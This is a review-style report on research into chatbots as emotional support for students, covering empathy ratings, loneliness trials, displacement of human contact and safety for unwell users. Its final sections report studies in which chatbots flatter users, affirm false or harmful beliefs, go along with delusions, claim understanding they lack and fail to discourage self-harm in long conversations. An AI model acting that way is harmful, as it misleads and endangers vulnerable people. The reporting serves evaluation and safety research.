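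*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether labelling a reply as human or AI is enough to change how people respond to it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote replies to people's emotional situations, and the researchers attributed them either to a person or to AI. When participants believed a person had written the replies, they found them more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The pattern held for short and long replies, quick and delayed ones, and several language models.

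Believing that the author is human has a modest effect on ratings. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a class project, puts the effect in the first study at 0.34 standard deviations. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who believed the author was human would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

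Even participants who were told that a person wrote the reply rated it lower if they suspected that AI had helped. Disclosing that help may not prevent the lower rating. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people read advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with AI. They rated the "human" advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than the "AI" advice, and the gap between the "human" and joint advice was almost identical. A tutor's kind email could therefore lose much of its value if ChatGPT polished it. Perry, who led the research by Rubin and colleagues, warns in British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that words may come to feel hollow as people assume that AI wrote every message.

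Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026) and found both effects. Ong calls the higher ratings for AI's wording the "AI advantage" and the lower ratings for replies labelled as AI the "AI penalty". Perry and Michael Inzlicht, who wrote in praise of empathic AI, both co-wrote the review, so people on opposite sides of the argument agree on these findings. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) points out that the two effects are compatible, because people are judging the reply in one case and its source in the other.

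### When it helps that nobody is judging

Some experiments have found that a supportive message helps more when people believe it comes from an AI. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 employed American adults to imagine arriving late for work and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Everyone then heard the same supportive message, which the researchers attributed to either a colleague or an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI worried 0.44 standard deviations less about being judged and reported 0.57 standard deviations less anxiety. A second experiment, which replaced the colleague with a stranger from a support hotline, gave similar results.

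This fits what students say about embarrassment, but it conflicts with Rubin and colleagues, whose participants felt better when they believed a person had written the response. The kind of trouble someone is in may explain the difference. Someone who has just been told off is likely to dread another person's opinion, and the student who failed her exam may feel the same about her tutor. A student who is grieving or homesick has less reason to fear judgement and may care more that a person has taken the time to write. This is only a guess, and the two teams' different methods could also explain the conflicting results.

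The benefit was weaker in real exchanges. When 448 people wrote about a bad encounter of their own and got one reply from either a person or an AI, the AI group again feared judgement less but was no less distressed, anxious or stressed.

In two later experiments, all participants talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers told half of them that it was a trained hotline worker. Participants who knew it was an AI were more likely to say that it had exceeded their expectations of empathy, and in the one experiment that measured effectiveness, they rated the support as more effective. Their expectations had been very low. In one of the experiments, participants beforehand rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.77 out of 7 and humans' at 6.18. Exceeding such low expectations doesn't show that the chatbot gave more comfort when people knew it was an AI. Some of those who were told they were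 talking to a hotline worker may also have guessed that it was a machine, which would have lowered their ratings for a different reason.

### Which source students choose

Only a few of these experiments used students. The best are two with undergraduates at a large American public university, reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). In the first, 196 students read about 20 misfortunes, such as finding that a parent had died in his sleep, and imagined each happening to them. Each time, they chose a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were accurate.

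In the first experiment, participants chose the human deck 57.8% of the time. About 69% of them chose it in most rounds, and 16% mostly chose AI. Yet they rated the AI's replies 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale and 0.84 points higher for making them feel heard. In the second experiment, 195 students chose between AI and better human writers, some of whom were crisis responders. They picked the human deck 62.1% of the time, and the AI's lead in the ratings shrank to about 0.2 points.

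Two further experiments with adults gave similar results. In one, 148 people wrote about their own lives, knowing they would receive real replies to some of what they wrote. They asked for a human reply 58.4% of the time.

A preference of roughly 60 to 40 is mild, but it may understate how students feel, because people with nothing at stake over 20 rounds might try both decks out of curiosity. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that participants in other studies, by Rubin and colleagues, preferred a slower human response to a fast one from AI.

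The higher ratings for AI also need careful interpretation, because students rated only the replies they had chosen and may have turned to AI for the situations where they expected it to do well. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that in live conversations of about 12 exchanges, AI support was better only for people who had chosen it. This could also be why students who already use ChatGPT for comfort think well of it. Their ratings are weak evidence of how a student would feel if her university sent her to a chatbot when she had asked for a person.

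The undergraduates thought that more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones, by 0.78 points on a five-point scale, which doesn't fit well with Perry's argument. Wenger and colleagues suggest that they may have answered as if the AI were a person, or may not have considered that its replies took it no effort. The length of the replies could also have misled them. In the live conversations in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, the chatbot wrote about 57 words per turn and human listeners about 15.

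But Perry seems to be right that effort matters. Students rated a human reply one point higher for empathy for each extra point of effort they saw in it, compared with 0.59 points for an AI reply. Five research assistants wrote the human replies in that experiment, 40 each, and this workload may have shown in their replies.

### Prejudice, or a wish for someone's effort

The AI penalty has two main explanations. One is that people mistrust an unfamiliar technology, which Ong and colleagues consider, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*. Such mistrust should lower ratings of everything labelled as AI and fade as people get used to chatbots. The other is that people want someone to have chosen to care about them. In that case, the penalty should fall mainly on replies that express shared feeling or concern, and familiarity should not remove it.

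The penalty probably comes partly from general mistrust of AI and partly from the absence of a person who cares. Rubin and colleagues found that it arose mainly with replies that emphasised emotional sharing and care, as the second explanation predicts. But readers of the medical advice also thought it less reliable, by 0.28 standard deviations, when they believed AI had written it, and reliability does not depend on anyone's concern for the reader.

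Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning new students to use a chatbot for emotional support or to do without one, and testing both groups with labelled replies at the start and end of the year. If the penalty is prejudice, it should shrink among the chatbot users for every kind of reply. If it reflects a wish for someone's care, it should persist for the caring replies even when students have come to trust the chatbot's practical advice. The penalty could also shrink because students had come to expect less from people, so the researchers would have to check that ratings of replies with a human label had not fallen.

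A quicker experiment would use only human senders and give every student the same reply. Some students would learn that a volunteer had read their message and chosen to answer it, and others that the volunteer had sent a standard reply with one click. If effort and choice are what people value, learning about the click should make the reply less comforting by about as much as an AI label does.

There is little evidence on whether people mind comfort from a machine less as they get used to AI. The undergraduates studied by Wenger and colleagues, who were about 19, chose human replies at least as often as the two groups of adults, whose average ages were 37 and 38. This is weak evidence against the idea that a generation used to AI will stop minding, and the experiments were not designed to compare ages. But in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, conversations with AI shifted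 people's preferences even when they had not chosen to talk to it, so these preferences can change after fairly little contact.

### What one reply cannot show

Most of these studies measure how people feel right after they read a single message. Students who use a chatbot for comfort may have dozens of conversations with it, and their first impressions may not last. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), users of companion chatbots at first saw a new chatbot much as they saw their own, but by the second week their views of the two had diverged on 16 of 22 measures. Conversations also give a chatbot more chances to go wrong. For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 real conversations between office workers and language models and found that one poor reply substantially lowered the empathy rating for the whole conversation.

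Repetition is another problem, noticeable only over many replies. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, comfort people in simulated conversations. The replies scored well, but their phrasing and tactics were far more alike than those in human replies. A student who finds such replies moving at first may come to find them formulaic.

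The human replies in these studies are a limited comparison as well, since they nearly always come from strangers writing for pay or course credit. The results show that a labelled AI can match or beat a stranger's written reply, but not that it can match a flatmate or tutor who knows the student, whose relational empathy depends on a shared past and on being there next week. The studies also don't compare the chatbot with no reply at all, the comparison that matters most to supporters of chatbots.

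### Practising with an AI to comfort people better

If AI is good at finding comforting words but people want to hear them from a person, AI might help by teaching people what to say. Kumar and colleagues tested this in their main experiment with a website called Lend an Ear. They asked 968 American adults to comfort an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or whose parent had just died. Each participant had three conversations of about four minutes. Between conversations, some got feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human expert, some had both, and a control group had neither.

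The coach mostly told people to acknowledge the other person's feelings, stop giving unsolicited advice, and encourage the person to say more. Compared with the control group, coached participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on a combined score for such behaviour. Those who only watched the videos, which last 92 seconds in total, improved by 0.55, and those who received both the coaching and the videos improved by 1.26. The coached participants did not all start to sound like chatbots, and they rarely copied the coach's suggested sentences.

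The experiment also showed that people overestimate how well they express empathy. After their conversations, 87% of participants said they had clearly shown that they understood, but an AI's scores of the conversations supported this in only 9% of cases. People who described themselves as empathic did no better than anyone else. Kumar and colleagues use the term "silent empathy effect" for feeling empathy but failing to express it. A tutor who cares about his students may therefore leave them feeling unheard and is unlikely to notice.

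The size of the improvement is less certain. GPT-4o both coached participants and scored their conversations, using the same list of behaviours, so participants may partly have learned what earns a high score. Only 21.6% of those with the coach improved by more than chance variation could explain, against 2.9% of the control group. Human readers tended to agree with the scores when they compared pairs of conversations. The paper estimates that they would prefer a coached conversation about two thirds of the time, but the preference rates it reports for smaller and larger score gaps suggest a figure nearer 60%.

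Nobody in the experiment comforted a real person, and the researchers did not check whether the skill lasted beyond the session. Practising with AI is still promising for personal tutors, residence staff and student volunteers, who could rehearse a difficult conversation before having one. It should also largely avoid the AI penalty, because the tutor chooses his own words and the student hears them from someone who has made time to see her.

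## Does talking to a chatbot reduce loneliness or replace other people?

The evidence is strongest that talking to a chatbot improves mood. If the student who failed her exam talks to one every night for a fortnight, she may well feel better each time she closes the app. But we can't infer from this whether she is less lonely at the end of the fortnight, or whether she has stopped ringing her sister because she has already talked the day over with the chatbot. People often confuse these questions. They cite improved mood as proof that chatbots relieve loneliness, or they see that lonely people use chatbots a lot and conclude that chatbots take people away from their friends.

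### Two weeks with a stranger, a chatbot or a journal

The best test with students comes from the University of British Columbia, where Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and three colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester. They published the results in 2026 in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned each student to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow first-year, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence about their day. All the students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale beforehand and on day 15, with a short survey every day in between.

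Li's team tried to make its chatbot, Sam, a good companion. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, inside Discord, a messaging app that many students already use. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, the researchers told Sam to pay close attention, respond with empathy and act as a cheerful, encouraging friend to someone new to college. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that they modelled Sam on a perfect roommate who always listens and never judges. Sam also had a memory, so it could ask about a barbecue a student had mentioned days before. The researchers expected Sam to help about as much as a random student would.

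Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% among those who texted Sam. Texting Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day. These percentages are hard to judge because they depend on where the scale starts. On a version of the UCLA scale that runs from 20 to 80, a student who began at 40 would end at about 36 after texting a peer and 39 after texting Sam. Four points is a modest change, but loneliness scores usually change slowly, and the students exchanged only eight to ten messages a day.

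Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than the journal group did after writing. But only those who texted another student reported a rise in positive mood and felt less isolated. Li compares Sam to a painkiller, which relieves a symptom for a while without treating its cause.

### Why the fellow student helped more

The researchers had a language model rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and it scored Sam well above the human partners for empathy and engagement. The students, however, showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that students who talked to the chatbot missed having someone to comfort, since a student who comforts a homesick classmate learns that she matters to someone.

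The prospect of a friendship could explain the result just as well. About a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the pairs carried on, compared with 14% of the students who had chatted with Sam and 3% of the journal group. A classmate can also invite a student to a study group, where they can meet other people. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that the pairs had briefly met in the laboratory before texting, so each student could picture the other and might recognise them on campus.

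If the benefit came from the prospect of friendship, the trial does not show that human texts are more comforting than a chatbot's. That prospect would still be a good reason to prefer the classmate, because most lonely students want a friend. Researchers could test this by pairing some students with partners at a distant university they will never meet. If loneliness fell as much in those pairs, the exchange of support would probably be enough to explain the benefit. They could also build a version of Sam that asks for advice about its own invented troubles, though students might find it hard to care about a chatbot's problems.

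Li's students were assigned to write to Sam every day, even when nothing had happened, whereas most students open ChatGPT because something is bothering them. Conversations with AI seem to go better for people who have chosen them, as earlier experiments on single conversations found, so the trial may underestimate how much Sam could help a willing user. But the researchers assigned the human partners too, and those still helped. A great advantage of assignment is that the students who talked to Sam were not lonelier or keener on chatbots to begin with than the others.

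The participants were not very lonely on average, so the results may not apply to students who are. Dunn thinks a chatbot might do more for people with few chances to meet others, such as isolated older adults. The trial was fairly small. If the groups were equal in size, there were only about 50 human pairs, and one good or bad match affected two students' scores. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), a thesis on the same study, calls the evidence initial. The researchers stress that nothing in the evidence shows that Sam made anyone lonelier.

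### Trials in which chatbots reduced loneliness

At least one trial with students found a much larger benefit. In *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues gave 50 Chinese university students a chatbot called Psy-Bot for seven days and put another 50 on a waiting list. Loneliness fell by 0.60 standard deviations in the Psy-Bot group and did not change significantly in the waiting-list group. Loneliness also fell a little faster among the American undergraduates who used the Flourish app for six weeks than in their control group.

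The comparison groups account for some of the disagreement with Li's trial. Students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while Li's journal group had a small daily task and knew they were taking part in something. If both Sam and the journal slightly reduced loneliness, comparing them would hide the benefit. But this can't be the whole explanation, because loneliness hardly changed among Sam's users. Their low starting scores can't be the whole explanation either, since the students who texted each other had just as little room to improve.

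What the chatbots asked students to do probably matters more. Sam mostly listened, while Psy-Bot taught a new skill each day in 20- to 30-minute sessions. Students learned how to communicate, stand up for themselves, and settle into a new environment by gradually facing situations they would rather avoid. Some activities in Flourish, such as having a meaningful conversation, involve other people. Cachia and colleagues suspect that the improvement in loneliness came partly from such real-world actions, and they designed the app to encourage contact with people rather than only with AI.

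This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. Seven days is a short time to make friends, so some of Psy-Bot's users may have come to feel differently about the friends they already had, or may have expected to be less lonely after a course about loneliness. A fair test would give half the students Sam as it is and the other half a version also instructed to help them make a plan with another person each day.

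Shoshani and colleagues did not report whether students' loneliness changed in their trial of Kai, so the trial is weaker evidence on this question than it first appears. Students in the trial's therapy groups said being part of a group made them feel less isolated, so the groups may have reduced loneliness more than Kai did.

### When researchers assign chatbots to adults

Two experiments with adults come closer to testing whether chatbots make people lonelier. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that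 way reported larger effects on their relationships. But participants judged these effects themselves, and the main measure did not separate helpful effects from harmful ones.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a French experiment in which three researchers assigned half of 12,365 adults to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the rest lived as usual. Those who did enjoyed the conversations, but by the end of the month they were lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, thinks some conversations may prolong brooding, so that a person feels less like going out or phoning someone.

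The results are easier to reconcile given the sizes of the experiments. With about 6,200 people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. With 90 to 100 in each group, as in the trials of Replika and Sam, the difference has to be about 0.4 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, or somewhat less if researchers adjust for starting scores. The effect that the French researchers found may have been small, and both smaller trials could easily have missed it.

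| Trial | Who took part | Compared with | Length | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, in UBC Psychology | 296 students | A fellow student or a journal | 2 weeks | No better than the journal |
| Psy-Bot, in Wang and colleagues | 100 students | Waiting list | 1 week | Fell |
| Flourish, in Cachia and colleagues | 486 students | No app | 6 weeks | Fell slightly faster |
| Replika, in Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | Word games | 3 weeks | No clear difference |
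| Personal conversations, in Osmonbekov | 12,365 adults | Life as usual | 4 weeks | Rose |

The French experiment is the strongest evidence so far that chatbots can replace time with other people, because participants were randomly assigned to use them. But the control group had no daily task, so the extra meals eaten alone might have come from giving people any daily activity on a screen. Comparison with a group that spent the same time on word games, as in the Replika trial, would have shown whether conversation was the cause. The participants were also adults, many presumably with partners and jobs, while first-year students have to build a social life from nothing in a few weeks. That could make students more vulnerable to displacement, or being surrounded by people could protect them.

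### Heavy users over four weeks and over a year

The best-known study of heavy use is easy to misread because it was a randomised trial but did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or anything they liked. An early version of the paper reported several differences between these conditions, but the later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant ones.

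Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much time to spend, and someone having a bad month may both talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less. Every participant used the chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, which Fang and colleagues note could be due to holidays or the time of year.

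Heavy users of Kai, by contrast, did better than light users, perhaps because students who were benefiting kept using it. Because people in both studies chose how much to use the chatbot, the link between use and outcomes is weak evidence of the chatbot's effect.

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps somewhat, because it shows whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who started using chatbots more for company later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. Chatbot use did not significantly predict changes in a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk told 404 Media that the effects in both directions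 were small and warned against calling the pattern a spiral.

A second year-long study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. The standardised link from use to time with people was −0.17, and the link from time with people to wellbeing was about 0.14. Multiplying the two shows that a person whose use was one standard deviation higher would have wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through spending less time with people.

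The study also tests displacement less well than its length suggests. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and wellbeing, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot reduced that time or filled hours participants already spent alone. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return, and heavy users were less likely to return than light users.

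*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) followed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges through a semester. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely eight weeks later. But feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The link with lower loneliness appeared only among students who already had plenty of support from family and friends.

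That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots are most useful to students who have nobody. It also seems to contradict the Kai trial, in which students with less support had larger reductions in anxiety. The two results could both be true if a chatbot can calm students whatever their circumstances but can relieve loneliness only when they have other people to turn to. A student with friends might, for example, use it to work out what to say to one of them after an argument. However, Hu's findings are correlations, and Hu did not measure how much time students spent with other people.

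### Friends, family and professional help

The worry that chatbots will replace other people at universities predates all these studies. In 2024 Joseph Crawford of the University of Tasmania and three colleagues published a survey of 387 students around the world. Times Higher Education reported that students who used ChatGPT more felt somewhat supported by it, while those who got their support from friends and family were less lonely, had better grades and were less inclined to leave university. The paper described human relationships weakening, perhaps without users noticing, but a single survey can't show change over time. Crawford also acknowledged that it was unclear whether AI use led to poorer performance or the other way round. The students were using an early version of ChatGPT, mainly for coursework, so the study is now more useful as history than as a guide to how students behave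 today.

Crawford's other concern, which has held up better, was that the university loses sight of students who take their troubles to ChatGPT instead of to advisers and counsellors. This would matter even if the chatbot's advice were excellent, because a tutor who never hears about a problem cannot connect it with the student's missed seminars.

Some young people say they use AI in place of other people. In a 2026 BACP survey, 46% of 16- to 24-year-olds said they had used AI instead of turning to a real person about their mental health, 31% instead of talking to a friend and 20% instead of speaking to a therapist. A quarter said it had made them feel less lonely. The 46% is higher than most surveys' estimates of how many students use chatbots for their mental health at all, which suggests that respondents understood the question broadly. "Instead of" is also ambiguous, since some respondents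 may not have spoken to anyone even without AI.

A chatbot can replace contact with other people without taking up much of a student's time. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged just over five minutes a day, too little to cut much into anyone's social life. Yet five minutes may be enough to make a student feel better on a bad day, when she would often have rung her sister. Her sister would have learned from the call that something was wrong, and it might have led to a visit. The loneliest Kai users spent more time with it, about two hours a week, so for some students the time itself could matter.

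The evidence on whether chatbots replace professional help is mixed. Kai users became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy. In the surveys, though, students who had had therapy were more likely than others to use AI for their mental health, which suggests that many of them use chatbots alongside other help. Cibyl's trend figures can't show whether chatbots are replacing friends, because the sample changed too much. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, describes displacement as documented for some groups of users but not yet measured as a causal effect across a population. The French experiment begins to measure that effect in adults, but there is no comparable research on students.

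### How to settle the direction of cause

Surveying the same people again, however often, will not be enough to establish whether chatbot use affects loneliness. Suppose a student fails an exam in January, turns to a chatbot in February and is lonelier in March. Her answers would show chatbot use coming before loneliness, although the exam caused both. Researchers can adjust only for the events they thought to ask about.

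Forcing students to use a chatbot, or forbidding it, would remove this problem at the cost of making the use artificial. A compromise is to randomise an offer. At the start of the year, researchers could give half of a large group of first-years a free subscription and occasional reminders that they can use it to talk things over, and leave the other half alone. Everyone would remain free to use any chatbot or none. The effect on those who use one because of the offer is then

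effect of use = (L₁ − L₀) / (U₁ − U₀),

where L₁ and L₀ are average loneliness with and without the offer, and U₁ and U₀ are the shares of students who talk to a chatbot for support. If the offer raised that share from 35% to 60% and average loneliness by half a point, the effect of use would be 0.5 / 0.25, or two points (the numbers are invented). The calculation assumes that the offer affects loneliness only by changing who uses a chatbot, and that it puts nobody off using one.

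Such a study would have to be very large, because most students would do the same with or without the offer. If loneliness scores had a standard deviation of ten points, detecting that half-point difference would take about 6,300 students in each group, so researchers would need to recruit at many universities. The study should last at least an academic year, since friendships form and fade over terms. To measure displacement, researchers should ask students by phone at random moments who they are with, because people are bad at remembering how much time they spent with others last month.

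A further group could test the opposite direction, whether loneliness leads students to use chatbots. Researchers would pair each student in this group with a classmate to text, as Li's team did, without mentioning chatbots, then count how often the students used one over the following months. If the new acquaintance made students less lonely and they then talked to chatbots less, loneliness would be causing at least part of the use.

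## Is a chatbot's reassurance safe for a student who is unwell?

Most of the trials and experiments so far involved people who were stressed, lonely or moderately anxious, so these studies are weak evidence about students who are becoming seriously ill. The Kai trial excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal or psychotic. Yet students with very low wellbeing are the most likely to use chatbots for comfort, and they usually use ChatGPT with no clinician involved. Harm can also be hard to notice, because a reply that makes a student's situation worse may still be soothing.

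### Agreeing with the feeling and agreeing with the belief

Suppose the student who failed her exam tells a chatbot at one in the morning that she is too ashamed to face anyone and that everyone would be better off if she left. A sycophantic reply might tell her that her shame makes complete sense, that she has been carrying a lot, and that stepping away can be a kindness to the people around her. A safer reply would also tell her that her shame makes sense, but would add that shame often convinces people they are a burden when their friends don't think so. It would then ask whether by leaving she means leaving university or ending her life.

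Both replies validate her feeling, but the sycophantic one also endorses her belief that other people want her gone, which is harmful whichever meaning she had in mind. The safer reply asks her directly whether she is thinking about suicide, as clinicians advise. Research has not found that asking someone about suicide puts the idea into their head.

Psychiatrists treating patients with delusions acknowledge how frightening an experience is without agreeing that it is real. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) call this non-collusive empathy in *Lost in Delusion*. To test whether chatbots can do it, they simulated 16-turn conversations between six models and 30 invented people in growing distress. Each person appeared in two versions, one with a delusion, such as the belief that the AI was a god, and one without.

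Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 went along with a person's delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B) in 53% to 61%. The models that failed detected distress about as often whether or not the conversation involved a delusion, but they were much less likely to direct the person to help when it did. The failures were associated with gradual acceptance of the person's premises over the conversation, not with emotional validation, so developers may not have to make chatbots colder to make them safer.

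A student who thinks she is a burden is usually not delusional, so these results apply to her only by analogy. Smaller open models also matter less for students who use ChatGPT than for a university or start-up that wants to build its own cheap chatbot.

### Sycophancy in ordinary advice

A chatbot's agreement can also do damage in everyday quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models then in use affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot agreed with them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again.

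The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery, because the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, while staying polite and empathic. A chatbot that simply asked for the other person's side might have had an effect between the two. But the experiment shows that how much people like a reply is a poor guide to whether it helped them. If the student decides that her flatmates dislike her and ChatGPT agrees, she may feel supported and stop speaking to the people most likely to notice that she isn't sleeping.

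Aquilina and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to sound warmer also makes it affirm more false beliefs, but the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that developers can limit the problem.

### When reassurance has to be repeated

Reassurance can harm an anxious student even when it is true. Suppose she has failed an exam and asks a chatbot whether the university will expel her. The chatbot correctly replies that one failed exam rarely leads to expulsion, and she relaxes. Twenty minutes later she wonders whether she described her situation properly and asks again, and by morning she has asked a dozen times.

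Therapists who treat anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder are familiar with repeated requests for reassurance. The relief a student gets from an answer encourages her to ask again sooner, and she never finds out that the worry would have faded without it. Therapists therefore try to help people tolerate the doubt for a while, and often ask relatives to stop answering the same question.

Friends tend to interrupt the loop without meaning to, as when a flatmate gets tired or points out that she has already answered the same question four times. A chatbot doesn't tire, and if the student opens a new conversation, it may have no record of the earlier questions. Constant availability, the feature students value most, could therefore make this problem worse. After the third identical question, a chatbot would do better to mention the repetition and suggest that the student wait an hour before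 asking again.

The evidence for this mechanism comes mainly from treating people, not from studies of chatbots. Anxiety fell on average among Kai's users, so constant access does not seem to keep most students repeatedly seeking reassurance. But Kai also included exercises for handling worry, which may explain the fall, and a minority of students could have got worse even though the average improved.

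### Long conversations

A chatbot's safeguards may work in its first reply but fail after a hundred, probably because pages of agreement and shared secrets make it more likely to continue in the same way. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real conversations. Eighteen people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots gave the researchers their chat histories. The researchers replayed 589 excerpts to newer models and collected the replies. When they added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

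The newer models still did better than the chatbots these people had used, mostly GPT-4o. Behaviour that fed delusions appeared in 86.2% of the original replies but in 15.6% of those from GPT-5.4. Other models improved much less, with rates of 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. Because the researchers picked excerpts that contained harmful replies, these figures don't estimate how often chatbots encourage delusions in general. The new models also had to continue conversations that an older one had already led astray. On the other hand, the test left out the memory features of real products, which could make matters worse.

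Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest the same. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) tested seven open models on counselling scenarios in a Chinese context. On questions of competence and referral, 15.4% of first replies broke ethical standards. Where the first reply was acceptable, 54.6% of conversations went wrong later, though several later replies offer more chances to fail than one. In an annex to *DistressBench*, a test described below, trained testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They were trying to provoke failures, and recorded violations in 18 conversations, most often sycophancy.

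Most of the Belgian students who used chatbots for their mental health talked for less than fifteen minutes at a time, which is too short for much of this to happen. The students at greatest risk are probably the few who talk for hours at night in one continuous thread.

### Risk that a student only hints at

A student in danger may never mention suicide. She might ask a chatbot to help her write thank-you letters to her friends, then ask how to find a new home for her cat. Each request seems harmless on its own, but someone who knew that she had failed an exam and stopped going out would want to ask her why she was making them.

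*Fixing AI's massive suicide problem*, a blog post by Koetsier based on an interview with a tester, reports that most models missed hints of this kind. GPT-4o and Grok did poorly, GPT-5 and recent versions of Gemini did well, and Gemini 3 Preview was the first to get full marks. This is weak evidence, and a model that gets full marks on a fixed set of hints may still miss one phrased differently. If the student asks about the letters on Monday and the cat on Thursday, in separate conversations, the model may not have both facts.

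Earlier models also had trouble with questions of uncertain risk. In a test described by HealthDay, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None of the chatbots answered the most dangerous questions directly. But they did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk, where most of a worried student's messages would fall.

### What practitioners found in older models

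The best-known catalogue of problems comes from Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. Over 18 months in 2023 and 2024, they followed seven trained peer counsellors who instructed chatbots to provide cognitive behavioural therapy and then held 110 sessions with them, playing the client themselves. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions based on real counselling transcripts. From these judgements the researchers drew up 15 ethical risks in five groups:

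- **Poor fit to the person**, such as applying the same technique to quite different problems.
- **Poor collaboration**, such as dominating the conversation or reinforcing a client's false beliefs.
- **Deceptive empathy**, such as telling a client "I understand" and creating a false sense of connection.
- **Unfair discrimination** by gender, culture or religion.
- **Poor handling of crises**, including indifferent replies to suicidal thoughts and failure to refer people to help.

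One psychologist complained that the chatbot reduced a client's experience to "generic and rote definitions pulled from self-help books". *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, found that chatbots validated clients' unhealthy beliefs far more often than human peer counsellors did.

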